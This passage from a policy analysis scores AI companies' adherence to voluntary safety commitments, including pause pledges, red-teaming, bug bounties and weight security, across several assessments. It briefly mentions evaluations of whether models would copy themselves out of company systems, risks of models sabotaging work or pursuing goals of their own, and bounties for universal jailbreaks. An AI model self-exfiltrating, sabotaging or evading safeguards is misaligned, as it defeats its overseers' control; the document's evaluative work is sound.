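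The case against Google DeepMind and Meta is less certain. The institute reports that Google has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta has backslid, but it quotes no clause from either framework. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting both development and deployment in the two companies' frameworks. Both companies issued new versions in April 2026, so they may have made the change then. In February 2025, Google had already made its protocols depend partly on other developers' conduct. Meta's new framework still has a critical level, defined partly by the danger of continuing development, but defining a level does not by itself commit Meta to stop there. Until someone compares the old and new clauses, a scorer should attribute these two findings to the reviewers.

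### Three rules for a changed promise

One rule is to judge a company by the text in force at the time. This is fair in that companies can't follow a policy that doesn't exist yet, and they presented their frameworks from the start as documents they would revise. The Seoul text allows changes if companies publish them with reasons, as Anthropic did with version 3.0.

But in the Seoul text, companies also promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds. Permission to revise a framework doesn't obviously include permission to drop that promise. Anthropic itself had described version 2.2 as helping to satisfy its Seoul commitments. A scorer could accept version 3.0 as a legitimate revision of Anthropic's own policy and still hold the company to its Seoul promise.

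The rule's main weakness is that a company can avoid every breach by rewriting its promises in time. It also works only if the scorer keeps the old versions. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. A new version of the policy, published at the same time, extended the interval to six months. The evaluations were late under the version in force when they were done, but would have been almost three months early under the new one.

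Another rule is to judge a company by the original text of its promise. A company gets public credit when it makes a promise, and this rule stops it from keeping that credit if it later drops the commitment. However, the original text may allow changes. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed updates with board approval, although the company expected most updates to be incremental and later described version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite. Evidence can also be hard to find, because a company has little reason to keep testing its models against thresholds it has abandoned.

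The remaining option is to count withdrawal as a separate outcome, because marking an open withdrawal as a breach gives companies less reason to be open. Williams and Freund's argument supports this option. They say that if Anthropic couldn't implement adequate safeguards, it could pause and fall behind, use its escape clause and argue that it added little to the overall risk, or drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the last, though they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding the transparency measures that Anthropic did.

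The separate status needs a time limit, or it becomes a free exit. A company should get it only if it announced the change before the promise fell due. The scorer can then publish a second figure beside the adherence rate:

withdrawal rate = commitments withdrawn or weakened ÷ commitments made

Anthropic's promise to define the fourth safety level gets a different mark under each rule, if it came due when third-level safeguards were activated in May 2025. The promise no longer applied under the text in force. Under the original text, Anthropic kept it partly at best, because it had described capabilities that would require the fourth level but not the safeguards. Under the separate status, the promise counts as withdrawn, within two months of the due date.

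### OpenAI's promise falls due

OpenAI's promise to halt development has been tested. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It tightened security and paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, while some Astra training continued under the stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*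 (2026) reported that a broad release was coming soon.

"Partly kept" is the fairest mark for this promise. A lenient scorer could mark it as kept because OpenAI only had to halt until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it announced stricter controls on the day it issued its warning. OpenAI also did not formally place Astra at Critical until September. A strict scorer would object that the framework requires a halt, while Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported only a plan to "slow down development". OpenAI has not shown that all development stopped until the new safeguards met a Critical standard.

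The pause is still meaningful evidence, since OpenAI says the security work brought great cost and delays to its research. But the company was also responding to the July break-in at Hugging Face, so it might have paused some of this work without the promise. OpenAI also plans to revise the framework, which should not affect the mark for Astra because the promise had already come due.

### Four companies under three rules

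The table applies the rules to each company's promise to pause. "Not due" means there is no public finding that the condition in the current text has been met.

| Company | Text in force | Original text | Withdrawal as a separate outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not due | Undocumented since February 2026 | Withdrawn; a narrower promise to delay remains |
| OpenAI | Partly kept | Partly kept at best | Weakened in 2025; the remaining promise partly kept |
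| Google DeepMind | Not due | Undocumented | Weakened or withdrawn, according to the reviewers |
| Meta | Not due | Undocumented | Weakened, according to the reviewers |
| Adherence rate, with half a mark for OpenAI | 0.5 of 1 (50%) | 13 to 88% | 0.5 of 1 (50%); withdrawal rate 4 of 4 (100%) |

The wide range under the original text comes from the three undocumented cases. If all three promises had fallen due, the rate would be 13 percent (0.5 ÷ 4) if the companies had broken them all and 88 percent (3.5 ÷ 4) if they had kept them all. A critic who treats every withdrawal or weakening as a breach could give OpenAI zero too, which would lower the rate to 0 percent.

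The last column is the most useful. If a scorer used only the text in force, readers would see one partly kept promise and three that were not due, but not that all four companies had reportedly made the promise easier to keep. The withdrawal rate shows this, and the scorer doesn't have to accuse Anthropic of failing to pause on an occasion that nobody has identified. If a scorer counts only the changes that the policy texts and AI News' report support, the withdrawal rate is at least 2 of 4, or 50 percent.

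### Why an untested promise is not evidence of reliability

Counting promises that never fell due as kept, called vacuous satisfaction, can make a record look much better than it is. A company with ten such promises and one broken one would score 10 out of 11, or 91 percent, although its adherence rate is zero because it broke the only promise that fell due.

Suppose that a company is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable company pauses 90 percent of the time when it should, and an unreliable one 20 percent of the time. If the company has to pause and does, the chance that it is reliable rises from 50 percent to:

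(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82 percent

If the condition never arises, both kinds of company behave in the same way, so the chance stays at 50 percent.

When the company itself decides whether the condition has arisen, a quiet record can even count against it. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that one of its models crosses the threshold. A reliable company always admits this, and an unreliable one admits it half the time. A reliable company will then make no announcement 50 percent of the time and an unreliable one 75 percent of the time. After hearing nothing, the chance that the company is reliable falls to:

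(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 40 percent

These numbers are invented, but Anthropic did face this pressure. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, without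 waiting for a model to cross the threshold.

Anthropic does have a record on its related promise to strengthen safeguards as models become more dangerous. It activated its third-level safeguards in May 2025, and it says it has applied safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. This is evidence that it will take precautions at what it calls reasonable cost, but much weaker evidence about whether it would stop training while its competitors continued.

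### Have the White House commitments ended?

The text of the White House commitments ties their end to regulations "covering substantially the same issues", so a change of president did not end them. In May 2025, four months after President Biden left office, Anthropic still listed them among the commitments its policy helped to satisfy.

No federal regulation has replaced them either. In March 2026, the Trump administration recommended overriding state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks, according to Gallagher. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 do require safety frameworks, and the EU's code of practice places similar obligations on its signatories.

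The White House text doesn't specify whose regulations count or how much they must cover. The overlap is largest for severe risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, SB 53 concerns catastrophes, defined as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Signatories of the EU code must protect their models against theft, which closely matches the White House commitment on model weights. But a duty to follow a framework for catastrophic risks doesn't replace the promises to test for bias, reward outside testers or support AI education. The state laws also apply only to frontier developers, which may leave out White House signatories such as Adobe and Salesforce.

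The eight commitments as a whole are therefore best classed as "in force, partly superseded". When a clause ends for a particular company, a scorer should record the date and the law that replaced it. The company's conduct before that date should still count in the adherence rate.

### When a promise becomes a legal duty

A law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks does not stop them from weakening those frameworks. Gallagher considers this one of the main gaps in the current rules. A company that removes a safeguard from its framework may also remove its legal duty to maintain that safeguard.

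Anthropic's promise to pause was probably never a legal duty in California. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with no binding safeguards. That may be too harsh for the March 2026 edition, since the Future of Life Institute lists required safeguards in its section on weapons. OpenAI has also kept its voluntary framework separate.

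Scorers should count legal duties separately from voluntary promises. Under SB 53, a violation can cost a company up to $1 million. That is small for a leading developer, but it gives the company a reason to comply that a voluntary promise does not. If one rate covered both, a new law could raise that rate even if companies had become no better at keeping their voluntary promises.

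## Where do the scorings agree and disagree by type of commitment?

Other assessments support the White House scores on marking AI-generated content, where companies do comparatively well, and on model weight security, where outsiders know very little. They seem to contradict the scores on red-teaming, public reporting, information sharing and rewards for outside testers. Most of those contradictions shrink when the comparison is limited to the same companies and the same test.

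### The other assessments

Melissa Heikkilä's July 2024 review for MIT Technology Review draws on answers from six of the first seven signatories (all but Inflection) and comments from outside researchers. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found that the companies had taken steps on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, and had invested in safety research. She found less progress on information sharing, rewards for outside testers and public reporting.

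Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* marked the same anniversary. Its main source, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, thought most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. His view is close to the result from the White House marks, where 77 percent count as kept if a single point is enough.

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026, sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains, and asked seven experts for letter grades. The experts decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. Their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't check how closely the experts agreed.

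Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, as it had in the Winter 2025 edition. Google DeepMind stayed at C and Alibaba Cloud at D-. Meta rose from D to D+, while Z.ai fell from D to D- and xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F. OpenAI may have slipped from its earlier C+, but its new grade is unclear because its score of 2.28 is listed as a C in the institute's table and a C+ in the text. The summer edition added indicators on serious incidents and military use, which may account for part of any drop.

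*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 developers disclose about their flagship models, using 100 yes-or-no indicators on subjects from training data to whistleblower protection. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. But only nine indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made some of the others stricter, so the fall doesn't measure how much more secretive companies became.

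Two scorers independently agreed on 89.4 percent of the transparency marks, compared with 75.6 percent of the White House marks. If both scorers said yes at the final rate, kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is 0.78 for the transparency scoring, compared with 0.51 for the White House scoring. Scorers can agree more easily on whether a company has disclosed a particular fact than on whether it protects children.

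SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. The ratings cover how a company identifies risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds for them, what it does to reduce them, and who is responsible. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence when grading safety frameworks, but its own experts decided the grades.

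These assessments overlap, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Two of the four researchers who scored the White House commitments, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the transparency index, and the White House scoring took its method from the index's first edition. The Future of Life Institute uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research.

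### Why a grade is not an adherence rate

An index measures a company's conduct against its own standard, whether or not the company promised to meet it. The Future of Life Institute gave both DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud an F for risk assessment, but neither company signed the White House or Seoul commitments, so neither broke them.

A high grade doesn't show that a company kept its promises either. Anthropic got the institute's highest grade for safety frameworks, a B-, a few months after withdrawing its unconditional promise to pause. IBM scored 95 out of 100 for transparency, the highest in that index's history, including all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, such as data, computing power and water. But it got no points for its White House commitments on red-teaming, model weight security or rewards for outside testers.

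Indexes can still help with counting promises, because their evidence often shows what a company did. The Future of Life Institute, for example, lists who tested each flagship model before release and what each bug bounty covers. A scorer can compare those facts with the wording of a promise and ignore the index's grade.

### The comparison by type

The table lists scores for the White House commitments alongside one other finding for each type. The scores cover 16 companies up to 31 December 2024. The White House commitments do not cover safety frameworks or pausing.

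| Commitment type | White House score | Other finding | Date and number of companies | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Heikkilä: companies had taken steps | July 2024; 6 | Signs of progress |
| Information sharing | 53% | Heikkilä: less progress | July 2024; 6 | Signs of progress |
| Model weight security | 23% | METR: 11 of 12 frameworks cover it | December 2025; 12 | Presence in the framework |
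| Rewards for outside testers | 34% | Future of Life Institute: 5 of 9 companies have a programme | June 2026; 9 | Existence and scope of a programme |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Heikkilä: companies had taken steps | July 2024; 6 | Signs of progress |
| Public reporting | 64% | Wan and colleagues: 41 out of 100 | Flagships of May 2025; 13 | 100 disclosures, most of them never promised |
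| Safety frameworks | None | Future of Life Institute: grades from B- to F | June 2026; 9 | Experts' view of quality |
| Pausing | None | Future of Life Institute: four companies weakened or voided pledges | June 2026; 9 | Changes to earlier pledges |

### Red-teaming

Heikkilä counted red-teaming among the areas of progress, but it scored only 35 percent in the White House study. The marks that Wang and colleagues published make it possible to close the gap in steps:

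- All 16 signatories: 17 of 48 points, or 35 percent.
- The seven companies Heikkilä asked: 12 of 21, or 57 percent.
- The six that answered her: 12 of 18, or 67 percent.
- The same six, without the indicator that requires tests in all five risk areas: 10 of 12, or 83 percent.

The choice of companies accounts for about 31 of the 48 percentage points between the first figure and the last, and the stricter standard accounts for the other 17. The last step is the most debatable. The White House text lists the five areas, but a journalist looking for signs of progress would give a company credit for testing four of them.

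Transformer and the White House marks agree on one gap, which is testing whether models can replicate themselves. Stein-Perlman said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this, and neither company got the White House point for risk coverage. Meta told Transformer that it did not test specifically for self-replication but did assess its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a precursor.

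The two assessments differ sharply on OpenAI. Wang and colleagues gave it every point for the White House red-teaming commitment, while Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed internal tests of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." The assessments disagree because Wang and colleagues excluded press reports. That difference in evidence doesn't settle whether a week of hurried testing satisfies a promise that sets no minimum.

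OpenAI and Anthropic also look much weaker in the Future of Life Institute's index, where both got a C+ for risk assessment. The experts faulted all nine companies for running no human uplift trials on their current flagship models. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks. The experts also objected that almost no company has independent reviewers check its safety evaluations, and that OpenAI's outside tests finished only after its staff were already using the model widely. A company can keep the White House commitment and still get a C+, because the commitment asks for outside experts and covers public releases but doesn't require any of these measures.

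### Public reporting

Assessments of public reporting range from praise to a score below half. MLex reported that Ben Buchanan, then the White House's AI adviser, said in September 2024 that companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a report with each major new system. Two months earlier, Heikkilä had found comparatively little progress. Wang and colleagues gave the 16 signatories 64 percent, and the 13 companies in the transparency index scored 41 out of 100.

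Buchanan and Heikkilä may have been judging different things. Buchanan spoke of whether a report exists and contains test results. Companies do well by that measure, since at least 10 of the 11 releases counted earlier in three product lines got a report, though some were late. The reports' contents are less complete. The six companies that answered Heikkilä earned 22 of 24 White House points (92 percent) for reporting capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses, but 12 of 18 (67 percent) for safety evaluations, societal risks and the results of adversarial tests.

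This split can also reproduce the order Heikkilä found, with red-teaming ahead of safety reporting. Red-teaming scores 83 percent without the demand for full coverage, and safety reporting scores 67 percent. Both figures use indicators selected after the fact, so they show only that her review and the White House marks are compatible. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, similarly told Transformer that companies claimed to have done thorough red-teaming, but outsiders did not know the results or exactly what the tests looked for.

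The transparency score is lower mainly because it covers much more than the companies promised. Anthropic earned all seven White House points for public reporting, yet Wan and colleagues place it in their middle group, which averages 36 out of 100. Anthropic earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model, which include training data, energy and water. The White House commitment doesn't mention any of these three.

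Without those 34 indicators, the average for all 13 companies rises from 41 to 48 percent:

(13.8 + 17.8) ÷ (30 + 36) = 31.6 ÷ 66 = 48 percent

The average score is 13.8 out of 30 points for the model itself and 17.8 out of 36 for its use after release. The remaining indicators include many that no company promised to meet, such as naming its five largest business customers. The companies also differ, since only six of the 13 signed the White House commitments.

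The scores also depend on the rules for evidence. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the transparency index, and all 13 could respond to their first scores. The average rose by almost ten points from the first scores to the final ones, mostly because of these responses. The researchers who scored the White House commitments describe no such round, so some of their zeros might have become ones if companies had been able to point to a document the researchers had missed.

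An experiment by Wan and colleagues suggests how much a careful search can miss. For the six companies that did not submit reports, they ran an AI agent alongside their own search. On average, the agent found relevant information the researchers had missed for 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information they had found for eight. It also returned irrelevant pages that looked useful, so the researchers still had to check everything it found. Better information on an indicator may not change its score, but a zero based on one search does not prove that no relevant information exists.

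### Information sharing

Heikkilä found comparatively little progress on information sharing, but the six companies that answered her earned 20 of 24 White House points for it, or 83 percent. This time, comparing the same companies widens the disagreement, because these six did much better than the other signatories. The disagreement comes from the scoring standard, which gave 18 of the 20 points for group membership and the other two for sharing information with government. If only sharing with government counted, the six would score 33 percent, which fits Heikkilä's view better.

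Only one of the ten indicators in the Future of Life Institute's "Information Sharing" domain concerns reporting serious incidents to governments and other companies. The domain also covers whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model), describes how its models should behave, answers the institute's survey and supports safety regulation. Anthropic's B+ in this domain is therefore weak evidence of whether it passes warnings to its competitors.

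If partial compliance counts as half, the Brennan Center's ratings for the elections accord come to 50 percent for working with the industry, which is close to the White House figure. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the accord had different signatories and a different subject.

### Rewards for outside testers

The White House study, Heikkilä and Transformer all found weaknesses here, but they disagree about which companies fell short. The White House study gave OpenAI and Microsoft both available points. A few months before the study's cutoff, Stein-Perlman had told Transformer that OpenAI's bug bounty left out problems with its models, and that the programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

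For Google, Microsoft and Meta, the scorings differ mostly because they apply different standards. Stein-Perlman himself thought that a bounty with many exclusions arguably complied with the commitment's vague wording. His criticism of OpenAI conflicts more directly with the full marks, because a programme that excludes the models is hard to count as including the company's AI systems. OpenAI may have widened its programme between July and December 2024, or the scorers may have relied on a separate scheme.

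Anthropic also earned both White House points, but missed the bug bounty point in the transparency index, which requires a public programme that covers the model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's programme is private, and participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method that works on a whole class of forbidden questions. The White House text doesn't require a bounty to be open to everyone, so the private programme can count as keeping the promise.

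The institute contradicts itself on Meta. It praises Meta for bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but the evidence it gave its experts describes a programme limited to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. A scorer should follow the more detailed evidence until Meta's rules show otherwise.

A bounty may also attract few reports if researchers fear that the company will sue them. Wang and colleagues cite work by Shayne Longpre and others, who found companies' rules on this unclear and uneven. The White House indicators don't cover legal protection, which the 2025 transparency index scores separately. A company could therefore earn both White House points even if its terms of service deter researchers from reporting.

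### Model weight security

The widest gap in the table is on weight security. Companies earned 23 percent of the points for that White House commitment, while METR found that 11 of 12 safety frameworks cover it. Eight of the White House signatories have published a framework, and all eight frameworks include a section on protecting weights. Those eight companies earned 8 of 24 points for weight security, or 33 percent, so the difference in which companies were scored explains about ten percentage points of the gap.

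The remaining disagreement comes from what counted as evidence and when it was collected. METR checked whether a framework includes security measures, while the White House scorers looked for a description of what the company was already doing. Five of the eight frameworks also came out after the White House scorers stopped collecting evidence. Neither scoring shows how well a company protects its weights.

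The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how companies assess the cyberattacks their models could help with, but a company could assess those well and still protect its weights poorly.

### Where the assessments mostly agree

**Marking AI-generated content.** Heikkilä's positive view fits the White House scoring, where companies that had sound or pictures to mark earned 84 percent. The Future of Life Institute also praises Google DeepMind's watermarks, but its grades can't confirm the result for the industry, because watermarking is only one of nine indicators in a domain that also includes user privacy, military use and lawsuits over deaths. Chinese companies' labels are no evidence about voluntary promises, because a Chinese regulation has required labels on AI-generated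 content since 2025.

**Safety frameworks.** Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories have published a framework, as have five of the nine companies in the institute's index. The rates are similar, at 60 and 56 percent, but the index includes DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which never promised to publish one. The agreement on quality is more informative. The institute's experts complain that thresholds are rarely quantitative, and the Midas Project made much the same criticism in early 2025, although several companies have since rewritten their frameworks. The experts also object that OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group.

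**Pausing.** No assessment reports that companies' promises to pause have become firmer, and the institute reports that four companies weakened theirs. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, each proposal depends on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that others can verify. None of the companies committed to stopping first, and the proposals don't define what would start or end a pause, so a scorer should leave them out of the denominator.

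### What would a rescoring in late 2026 change?

The known steps since December 2024 would probably raise several White House scores by a few percentage points each. The table shows the estimated increases if a scorer kept the same criteria, accepted the evidence below, and left all other marks unchanged.

| Commitment type | Score in 2024 | Possible new points | Possible score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
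| Model weight security | 11 of 48 (23%) | 3: Cohere, Meta, Nvidia | 14 of 48 (29%) |
| Red-teaming | 17 of 48 (35%) | 2: Google, Meta | 19 of 48 (40%) |
| Rewards for outside testers | 11 of 32 (34%) | 1: Google | 12 of 32 (38%) |
| Public reporting | 72 of 112 (64%) | 2: Google, Meta | 74 of 112 (66%) |
| Information sharing | 34 of 64 (53%) | None | 34 of 64 (53%) |

Cohere, Meta and Nvidia had no points for weight security, but each has since published a framework with a section on it. The points they gain for this are the least certain in the table. Google had a framework before the 2024 cutoff and still got no point for its security controls, so a strict scorer might not give the other three a point either.

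In red-teaming, Google and Meta earned every point except the one for covering all five areas. Meta's safety report on its 2026 flagship, Muse Spark, includes tests of whether the model would try to copy itself out of Meta's systems, which addresses Stein-Perlman's earlier complaint. It also describes tests in which the model used software tools. Google had fallen short only on tool use, and it now lets its models run commands and search the web in its cybersecurity tests, according to the Future of Life Institute. A scorer would have to decide whether such tests cover the effects of tool use, which the White House text requires.

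Both companies have also published more results from these evaluations, which could earn them the reporting point for adversarial testing. But Meta might lose points elsewhere. Wan and colleagues found that Meta's transparency score had fallen by 29 points in a year, the second-largest drop after Mistral's 37. That score was for Llama 4, which is older than Muse Spark.

Google launched a reward programme specifically for AI vulnerabilities in 2025, with payments of up to $20,000. The programme could earn Google the point it lacked for a new bounty. OpenAI's 2026 bounty for GPT-5.5 offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to defeat the model's safeguards on biology, but it would not raise OpenAI's score because OpenAI already had both points.

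Government testing also could not raise the scores of OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had the point for sharing information with government. OpenAI gave US and British government institutes early access to GPT-5.5, and Anthropic gave the British one access to Claude Opus 4.7. The outside testers that the institute lists for Google and Meta are all private organisations. A scorer might give credit to companies that send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office under the European code of practice, but would first have to decide whether that counts as sharing voluntarily.

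The eight new points would raise the overall score from 53 to 55 percent, and model weight security would still have the lowest score. The estimate leaves out steps that nobody has yet collected. Together, the two indexes cover only six of the 16 signatories. Wan and colleagues invited at least six of the others to take part in the transparency index, but Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and Stability did not respond.

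Some scores could also fall. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to the US government's consortium, so a new scorer would have to check that the consortium still operates and that the companies are still members. Apple has the most room to improve. It had signed only five months before the first count, and by December 2026 it had been a signatory for 29 months.
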